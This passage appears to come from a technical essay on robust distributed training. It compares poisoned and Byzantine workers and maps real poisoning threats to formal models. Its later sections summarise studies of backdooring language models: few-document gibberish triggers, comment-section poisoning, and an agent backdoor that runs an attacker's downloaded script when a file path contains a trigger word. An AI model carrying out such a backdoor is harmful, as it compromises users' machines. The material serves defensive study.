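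If no worker is corrupted and the server uses the plain average, the uniform stability is at most 2γC²T/(nm), where γ is the step size. With f poisoned workers and SMEA, it is at most

2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)),

and Boudou and colleagues construct cases that reach the same order. The first term is fm times as large as the second. Even one poisoned worker among many, with 400 examples per worker, therefore makes the bound about 400 times as large as it would be without the attack.

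### How one example can change every step

The effect is easiest to see with three workers, one of them poisoned, and the loss xθ. The gradient on an example x is x for every θ. Worker 1 holds only zeros, worker 2 holds only −C, and the poisoned worker 3 holds a value just below C. SMEA averages the two closest messages, from workers 1 and 3, so θ goes down.

If one of worker 1's m examples is replaced with −C, worker 1's message changes from 0 to −C/m, which is slightly closer to worker 2's message than to worker 3's. SMEA then averages the messages from workers 1 and 2, and θ goes up. This happens in every round, so the parameters of the two runs move apart by about γC per round, even though worker 3 sends the same message in both.

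Poisoned workers cannot do much more than this. SMEA can exchange at most f of the n − f messages it selects, and no message can be longer than C. The exchange therefore moves the two runs apart by at most 2γC · f/(n − f) per round, which is γC in this example.

Byzantine workers face neither of the limits that protect the server here. They can send messages longer than any gradient, and they can change them as soon as they notice a difference. Suppose 5 of 15 workers are Byzantine, while five honest workers send C and the other five send −C. The attack can go as follows:

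1. The Byzantine workers send a value just below 3C. Together with the five honest workers that send C, they have a slightly smaller variance than the ten honest workers. SMEA selects this group and outputs almost 2C, twice the length of the longest possible honest gradient.
2. They watch one of the honest workers that send C. If one of its m examples is 0 instead of C, its message falls to (1 − 1/m)C.
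3. When they see this smaller message, they send a value just above −3C instead. SMEA now groups them with the workers that send −C and outputs almost −2C.

The two runs move apart by almost 4γC per round, while the exchange of messages limits five poisoned workers to γC. Boudou and colleagues use a milder version of this attack for their general lower bound. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, the uniform stability can be at least of the order of

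γC²T · (√(f/(n − 2f)) + 1 + 1/((n − f)m)).

If workers send the gradient of one randomly drawn example instead of the average over all m, the attack cannot begin until the changed example is drawn. The Byzantine workers then remember what they have seen, and the bound still holds if the number of rounds is at least of order m.

Reacting to the data gives Byzantine workers only part of their advantage. In the 15-worker example, they could instead send the same value, just below 3C, in both runs. If they chose it precisely enough, the changed example would make SMEA select the ten honest workers, and its output would fall from about 2C to about 0. The runs would then move apart by about 2γC per round, half as fast as before. To find the right value in advance, however, the Byzantine workers would need to know the honest messages almost exactly.

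Boudou and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the aggregator's output, which poisoned workers cannot push above C anyway. In the example, this would halve the effect of the reactive attack, from 4γC to 2γC. They have not yet analysed how the limit affects stability in general.

### How large the gap is

The table below compares the terms that the corrupted workers add to the uniform stability for 100 workers, leaving out the common factor γC²T and other constants.

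| Corrupted workers | Poisoned: f/(n − f) | Byzantine, at least: √(f/(n − 2f)) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 45 | 0.82 | 2.12 | 2.6 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 | 5.2 |

Uniform stability only bounds the generalisation error from above, so a large value does not by itself prove that a model does badly on new data. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a case with one example per worker (m = 1) in which the generalisation error is exactly 1/(4(n − f)) times the change in loss between the two runs. This happens, for instance, with the loss xθ if every honest worker but one always holds the same example and the remaining honest worker holds 0 or −C with equal probability. The factor is the same for both adversaries, so the gap in stability produces a gap in generalisation error.

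The ratio of the two generalisation errors is then at least of the order of (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the workers are corrupted. When just under half are corrupted, it exceeds √n/2, which is 50 for 10,000 workers.

However, the ratio does not depend on the number of workers for any fixed corrupted share between a third and a half. It grows without limit only if the corrupted share also approaches one half. Boudou and colleagues describe the effect of Byzantine workers as a strictly worse rate, but their proof supports this only for systems close to the point where no defence works. At 45% corruption, the formulas differ by a factor of 2.6, which is no larger than the constants they omit.

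The researchers also calculated both effects for 15 workers with one example each, C = γ = 1 and five passes through the data, with one to seven corrupted workers. With worst-case poisoned data, the generalisation error closely matched the upper bound, which is 0.026 for one poisoned worker, 0.15 for five and 0.31 for seven. The Byzantine attack, which switched direction when a chosen honest message changed, caused a considerably larger error for every number of corrupted workers.

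This calculation confirms the theory in the setting designed for the proof, but it does not show how often such a setting occurs. Several earlier experiments on real datasets also found that test accuracy fell further under Byzantine attacks than under label flipping and similar poisoning attacks, but those poisoning attacks may have been far from the strongest possible. Boudou and colleagues argue that weak attacks cannot be the whole explanation, since a gap remains when both kinds of attack are as strong as possible. Their theorem does not show how much of the difference in the experiments comes from this gap.

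### Why the optimisation guarantees can still match

Farhadkhani and colleagues found that poisoned and Byzantine workers force optimisation errors of the same order. This is consistent with the gap in generalisation, because optimisation concerns only one run at a time. Optimisation error depends on how far the adversary can push the aggregator's output from the honest average, not in which direction.

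Stability depends on whether the adversary pushes in the same direction in both runs. If the output can be wrong by e in each run, a Byzantine worker can push it up by e in one and down by e in the other, so the outputs differ by 2e even if the honest averages are almost identical. The proof for Byzantine workers therefore has to add the two errors. A poisoned worker's gradients are similar in the two runs, so much of its influence cancels in the comparison.

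The 2024 result assumed fresh examples in every round, so the training loss is already the expected loss on new data, and there is no separate generalisation error for the adversary to increase.

The generalisation gap also depends on how much honest workers differ. The proof of the Byzantine lower bound sets half of the honest gradients to C and half to −C, the greatest heterogeneity possible with gradients of length at most C. Boudou and colleagues show that if workers are more alike, the term √κ · C in the upper bound shrinks to √(κ(ζ² + σ²)). This bound also covers poisoned workers, so neither adversary can make the runs diverge much when honest messages are similar.

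### Fewer corrupted workers and other aggregators

Most defenders hope that far fewer than a third of their workers are corrupted, and the theory is weakest in this range. With one Byzantine worker in 100, the upper bound allows an added term of order √(f/(n − f)), or about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a poisoned worker. But the largest term that Boudou and colleagues prove an attack can add is of order f/(n − 2f), also about 0.01. They conjecture that this smaller order is the true one for SMEA.

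Their reason is that when f is below n/3, any n − f messages that include all the Byzantine ones must also include honest messages from both sides, some near C and some near −C. The Byzantine workers therefore have to stay closer to the honest ones to avoid exclusion. If the conjecture is right, the gap is only a constant factor when f is below n/3. The calculation with 15 workers also showed a gap in this range, but a system that small cannot show how the gap grows.

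The proven gap also does not extend to strongly convex losses. For these, the two runs do not keep moving apart, and 1/μ replaces γT in the bounds. But the upper bound for poisoned workers contains f/(n − 2f), which is larger than √(f/(n − 2f)) once more than a third of the workers are corrupted. The attack that establishes the Byzantine lower bound uses the loss xθ, which is not strongly convex. For nonconvex losses, Boudou and colleagues give upper bounds for both adversaries.

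Both lower bounds apply only to SMEA. With 100 workers and f = 10, a server that runs SMEA by checking every possible selection must compare about 17 trillion groups in each round, so large systems need other rules. The upper bound for Byzantine workers holds for any robust aggregator, and the upper bound for poisoned workers holds for any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, however it selects them. Boudou and colleagues expect their attacks to work against a related filter that also selects messages by variance. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, they report a similar upper bound against poisoned workers, but proving the gap for that rule would require constructing a new attack.

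It may be possible to reduce the effect of poisoned workers further. Consider two training runs whose data differ in one example. With the plain average and a smooth, convex loss, a small enough gradient step moves the two runs' parameters further apart only through that example. Poisoned workers then bias the model but do not make it more sensitive to individual honest examples. SMEA loses this property when it switches between groups of workers. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust aggregator that keeps it, and whether one can exist is an open question.

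## Which model fits which real poisoning threat

To choose between these models, a developer has to work out what an attacker could control, what share of the system that is, what the attacker could see, and whether the same parts would stay corrupted. The attacker's goal also matters, because the guarantees limit average error and many attackers have narrower aims than raising it.

### Text scraped from the web

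Developers train language models mainly on text crawled from the web. Anyone can publish a page or leave a comment, so an attacker can add documents but can rarely delete other people's. The attacker has to write its documents before the developer collects the data. It can read the public web, but it does not know which pages the developer's filters will keep. The closest model is therefore contaminated examples, with an adversary that can only add examples and is nearly oblivious. Counting corrupted workers would not help, because shuffling spreads the bad documents over many machines.

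Adding poisoned examples to a dataset can be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images on the web, for about $60.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived copies with planted text and ran the pages through a standard processing pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying these three shares gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

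An attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try posting on about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they targeted only pages with comments. Automated posting can handle either number, but the researchers did not post on live websites, where spam protection might block many attempts.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents.

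The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The poison was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

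The experiments measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was already visibly damaged at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

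ε = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter model, the share was 0.0035%. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

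The main experiment tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so it could not have detected a threshold that rises slowly with model size, say from 110 to 240. The backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in models of all sizes tested, which is some evidence against such a rise. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

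### Why bounds on average error do not exclude a backdoor

At ε = 0.0000016, robust gradient estimation keeps the gradient error to about 0.0013σ, ignoring constants. The floor on ‖∇Q‖² is about 0.0000016σ². These guarantees are strong, but a model with a working backdoor can satisfy both.

The loss Q is an average over honest examples. If an honest example contains the trigger with probability p, and the backdoor raises the loss on such examples by H, then Q rises by pH. For a phrase that occurs in one honest example in a billion, an H of 10 adds only 0.00000001 to Q. If the phrase never occurs in honest text, p is zero and no bound on Q limits H.

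Bounds on the gradient have the same gap, because a theorem that guarantees a stationary point does not rule out a backdoor. Suppose a model has one weight w that matters only when the trigger is present. On honest examples without the trigger, changing w does not change the loss, so the derivative of Q with respect to w is zero at every value of w. If the derivatives with respect to the other parameters are also zero, the model is at a stationary point whether w is harmless or produces the full backdoor.

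This example also suggests why the number of bad documents can matter more than their share. If training uses one example at a time with a fixed step size, only the poisoned documents change w, so the same 250 documents would move it equally far among 12 billion clean tokens or 260 billion. Real networks do not reserve a weight for each trigger, so this is only part of an explanation. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may also contribute.

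Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a more realistic case exactly. A classifier must separate two overlapping groups of points. The attacker takes a share of one group, shifts these points in a fixed direction (the trigger) and relabels them as the other group. Clean accuracy changes only by an amount of the order of the square of that share, so poisoning 1% changes it by roughly 0.01 percentage points, ignoring constants.

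They also calculated how strong the trigger has to be. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many points, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work equally well against a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against a classifier that can learn a feature for it. This helps explain why neural networks are easy to backdoor. It does not explain why a constant number of poisoned documents can be enough as the training set grows, because the trigger still has to get stronger as the poisoned share falls.

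Filtering by gradients offers little protection when the poisoned share is 0.00016%, because the spectral filter's stopping rule then allows bad examples to lie about 2,700σ from the average.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when developers train a poisoned model further on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. It then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

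One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear in a victim's own request. At 0.1% poisoning, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models never issued it on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. Their average scores on general benchmarks were about the same as those of unpoisoned models. At the largest size, the poisoned model averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. The largest model's rate of issuing the command was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent reads.

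The documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, led to the 92.7%, while imitation dialogues that demonstrated the behaviour led to 3.2%. A filter that looks for suspicious dialogues would therefore miss the more dangerous prose documents.

The 0.1% in this study is about 500,000 documents. In single runs with the rare string, cutting this to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. So 250 documents may be enough for gibberish, but a harmful action that survives later training seems to need far more, at least in models of this size. The study cannot show whether more clean data would weaken the attack, because all three models trained on the same amount.

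Graf and colleagues found much less persistence. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, without a trigger. At 0.1% poisoning, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poisoning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Smaller models kept more of the effect, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. One plausible reason for the weaker persistence is that a general preference affects ordinary answers, which clean fine-tuning can change, whereas clean data rarely contain a trigger. But the studies also differ in model size and in the kind of text planted, so the lack of a trigger may not explain the difference.

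Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run. This works even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, but only for harm that takes the form of a recognisable action.

### Labels and documents from contractors

Companies also pay contractors to label data or write example answers. A dishonest contractor chooses everything in its own batch, which it delivers before training starts. It sees the instructions but normally not the other batches. Such a contractor is a poisoned worker, except that the developer can read the examples and not just the gradients.

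The corrupted share depends mainly on how many contractors there are. If 50 contractors supply equal amounts and one is dishonest, δ is 2%. Recording who supplied each example helps, because corrupted batches do less damage to averages than scattered corrupted examples when honest batches are alike. But contractors often specialise, and a firm that writes only medical answers will look unusual even if it is honest.

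A dishonest person may be a single employee of an honest firm. If the developer records only the firm's name, that person's bad examples are scattered through a mostly clean batch, and the contaminated-examples model fits better. Recording which employee wrote each example puts that person's work in a separate batch.

For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples again seems to matter more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a hidden call to an outside tool as the backdoor. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. In that setting, a contractor who supplied 2,000 examples could plant the backdoor, but an employee who wrote 200 could not.

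This threshold does not carry over to other behaviours. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen phrases a negative tone. They also note that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but that the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied", so any estimate of how many contractors are dishonest is a guess.

### Phones in federated learning

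In federated learning, phones or other devices ("clients") train a shared model on data that stays on each device. In each round, the server picks some clients, sends them the current model and combines the changes they send back. A user who feeds a phone false data turns it into a poisoned worker. An attacker who installs malware can make the phone send anything, as a Byzantine worker would. Even this attacker sees only the current model and the data on the phones it controls, not the messages from honest ones.

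The same phones may stay infected for months, but the server can rarely use their past behaviour as evidence. Google's keyboard app Gboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations. If 50 phones took part in each of 10,000 rounds, at most one phone in 2,000 would take part at all. The server would face different corrupted phones from round to round, so defences that rely on a worker's record or momentum would not work.

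In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) challenged researchers' assumptions about the share of corrupted phones, which were as high as 25% in leading papers on attacks and 50% in papers on defences. For Gboard, 25% would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones and break their protections, rent a large network of infected ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade security software and keep up with changes to the training program. Someone who could do all this might earn more from bank fraud or ransomware.

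Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% for attackers who only falsify data and 0.01% for those who control the software. With a billion phones, that is still a million and 100,000 phones respectively. They then measured accuracy, in per cent, when the server used the plain average:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients use false data | 0.01% of clients send false updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
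| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the last column is hard to reconcile with that. If the server picks 50 clients at random and 0.01% are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised client, yet accuracy on FEMNIST fell by ten points. Plain averaging doesn't limit the length of a message, so even rare attacks can do serious damage.

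The study gives stronger evidence for defences that need little computation. One is norm bounding, in which the server shrinks every update that exceeds a fixed length. With this or other robust rules, compromising even 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. The study covered only attacks on overall accuracy, so it does not show that a small share of compromised clients is harmless when the goal is a backdoor.

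*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to two kinds of attack. Breaking into real phones is expensive, so an attacker could realistically control less than 1% of clients. Creating fake clients is cheap, because one computer can imitate many phones, and an attacker might control more than 10%, but fake clients have no real data and their impact is more limited. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded fake clients, arguing that a provider with millions of fake accounts should first improve its identity checks. That is reasonable for Google or Apple, but less so for a small company that builds its app on third-party software.

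Papers still disagree about what share of clients an attacker could realistically compromise. *XFED* (2026) argues that silent malware could infect a significant share, while *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) considers small shares more realistic because large networks of infected devices cost so much. *BadSampler* (2024) keeps its attack within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed in 2021, but *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, still assumes that 10% of clients are compromised. The 2021 limits came from surveys and expert discussions, and neither their 0.01% figure nor *BackFed*'s 10% is based on a count of infected phones.

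A backdoor may need only a few compromised participants. *FedGraph* (2026) reports experiments in which several participants fine-tuned a language model together. A single compromised participant gave the backdoor an average success rate of about 10% under plain averaging. The paper's defence detected that participant only 30–40% of the time, a lower detection rate than when more participants were compromised.

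Federated learning between hospitals or banks involves at most about a hundred participants, all of whom join every round. If one hospital in ten is compromised, δ is 10%, and the server can keep a record of each participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider Byzantine behaviour unlikely here, since contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They found that false data did no damage even under plain averaging.

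### Training on strangers' machines

Some organisers train large models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. Earlier projects such as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience admitted only approved participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a training run for a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could join without approval or identification. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes another open run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

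The Byzantine worker is a realistic assumption here because the owner of a machine can change its software at will. In Covenant-72B, participants put their updates in online storage that all the others can find, so an attacker who waits might be able to read honest updates before sending their own. Critics of the Byzantine model usually doubt that an attacker would have this kind of knowledge.

Both open runs used a scoring system called Gauntlet. According to the Covenant-72B organisers, a validator, which plays the role of the trusted server, proceeds in each round as follows:

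1. It runs quick checks on every participant, for example whether its copy of the model is up to date.
2. For some participants, it measures how much the loss on a small batch of text falls when it applies their update.
3. It compares this improvement on the participant's assigned data with that on other data. If the update helps more on the other data, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
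4. It combines the results with a ranking from earlier rounds and selects the best contributors.

Before averaging, the system also rescales each update relative to the median length, so that no single one dominates.

These checks discourage laziness and crude sabotage, and the ranking relies on participants tending to stay good or bad. But the central test measures average loss on ordinary text, so an update that lowers this loss and also strengthens a backdoor could pass. The finished model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a conventionally trained model of similar size, which rules out severe general damage but not a backdoor.

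The corrupted share has no natural limit in an open training run, because one person can register many machines. In Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs), which makes fake participants expensive as long as the validator can distinguish real work from fake. A participant with a bad record could also return under a new name.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe another open run, Pluralis-8B. In it, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A central gatekeeper verifies each new machine's software package and decides where to place the machine. This check can stop a participant from joining with altered software, but it does not by itself prove what the machine computes afterwards.

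Pluralis-8B also departs from the standard theory because its organisers split the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine holds only one. Machines therefore pass intermediate results between stages, as well as combining their versions of the model with others at the same stage. If all 330 machines had been active at once and evenly spread, each stage would have had about 47. An attacker with ten machines would control 3% of the total, but 21% of a stage if all ten were in the same one. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes checks on the signals between stages and notes that earlier work on Byzantine training covers only gradients with respect to parameters. An open run of this kind needs protection for both the signals and the gradients.

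### What verified computation can remove

Organisers can limit a Byzantine worker by checking its calculations. In the simplest method, a second machine repeats the same step with the same parameters and examples, and the server compares the results. To pass, a worker must send the true gradient of some dataset, so the most it can do is poison its data. The rules must also fix which examples it uses in each round, or it could pick whichever examples do the most harm at that moment.

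Repeating every step doubles the computation. SENTINEL mentions earlier work that gave each worker a duplicate, and calls this approach naive. Repeating a random 5% of the steps adds only about 5% to the computation, and a worker that cheats in 60 rounds has only about a 5% chance of escaping detection. But it might need to cheat only once, so the server still has to limit the length of each message. The machine that repeats a step must also be honest. If the server picks it at random and 10% of machines are corrupt, about one check in ten is worthless. Different types of GPU can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the server has to tolerate small deviations, and an attacker can keep its changes small enough to pass.

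A zero-knowledge proof that the worker computed its messages correctly removes the need for a second machine and keeps the data private. Checking a proof is usually fast, but producing one has typically taken far more computation than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle when training a large model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang claim in the title of a 2026 paper, cited in *Training Witnesses* (2026), that such verification is possible for frontier AI training.

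Neither method checks whether the data are true, so a worker with false labels would still pass, as would 250 documents containing a trigger. Verification also does not lower the order of the minimum optimisation error, because poisoned and Byzantine workers force errors of the same order. It does remove the additional generalisation error that Byzantine workers can cause.

Verification prevents more attacks if the organisers also supply the data, as in Covenant-72B. A worker that must prove it used its assigned text can't send false gradients or choose false examples. The remaining threat is bad documents that were already in the text when the organisers collected it. Federated learning can't use this solution because its purpose is to learn from data that only the clients have.

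### A compromised machine in a company's own cluster

Most leading models train on machines that one company owns or rents, and these machines fail often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours (cited in Avraham et al.). Most came from faulty GPUs or memory. However, an interruption is easy to notice, and a machine that stops does far less harm than one that sends wrong numbers. The figures also don't measure deliberate attacks.

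An intruder who controls one machine can send anything, so the Byzantine model applies. A large model does not fit on one machine, so a worker in the theory's sense may be a group of machines. If 128 GPUs hold one copy of the model, 16,384 GPUs form 128 workers. A single compromised machine can corrupt its whole group's gradient, which makes one of the 128 workers Byzantine and δ about 0.8%.

Conditions otherwise favour the defender. All groups draw from the same shuffled data, so heterogeneity is close to zero and the error floor of order δζ²/μ almost disappears. The operator can keep records because the same machines stay in place for weeks, and it can repeat suspicious calculations on a trusted machine. However, robust aggregation is harder to add because machines usually save time by passing partial sums of gradients to one another instead of sending each gradient to a server. No machine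 then sees the individual gradients that a median or trimmed mean needs, and a corrupted machine can falsify a sum that includes other machines' work.

The greater danger is that the intruder can change more than one machine, including the shared training code, the stored copies of the model or the dataset. In that case, the server is no longer reliable, none of the guarantees apply, and ordinary computer security matters more than the choice of aggregator.

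The table lists the closest model for each setting.

| Setting | What the attacker controls | Plausible share | What it sees | Does the corruption persist? | Closest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text from the web | Documents it adds | Tiny; 0.00016% was enough for a simple backdoor | The public web, but not the filtered dataset | Yes, but any worker may receive the documents | Contaminated examples, nearly oblivious |
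| Contractors | Its own batch | One in the number of contractors | Its instructions and its own batch | Yes, while the company keeps buying from it | Poisoned worker; contaminated examples if one employee is dishonest |
| Phones | Local data or, with malware, all messages | Disputed: at most 0.01–0.1% for real phones, over 10% for fakes | The current model and the data on its own phones | Yes, but each phone rarely takes part | Poisoned worker or, with malware, a Byzantine worker with limited knowledge; changing corruption |
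| Strangers' machines | All messages | No fixed limit | The current model and possibly other updates | Yes, unless the attacker returns under a new name | Byzantine worker; poisoned worker if the organisers verify computation |
| Company cluster | All messages from one machine, perhaps more | One group of machines | The current model, or part of it, and partial sums | Until the operator replaces the machine | Byzantine worker; no model fits if the intruder reaches shared code or data |
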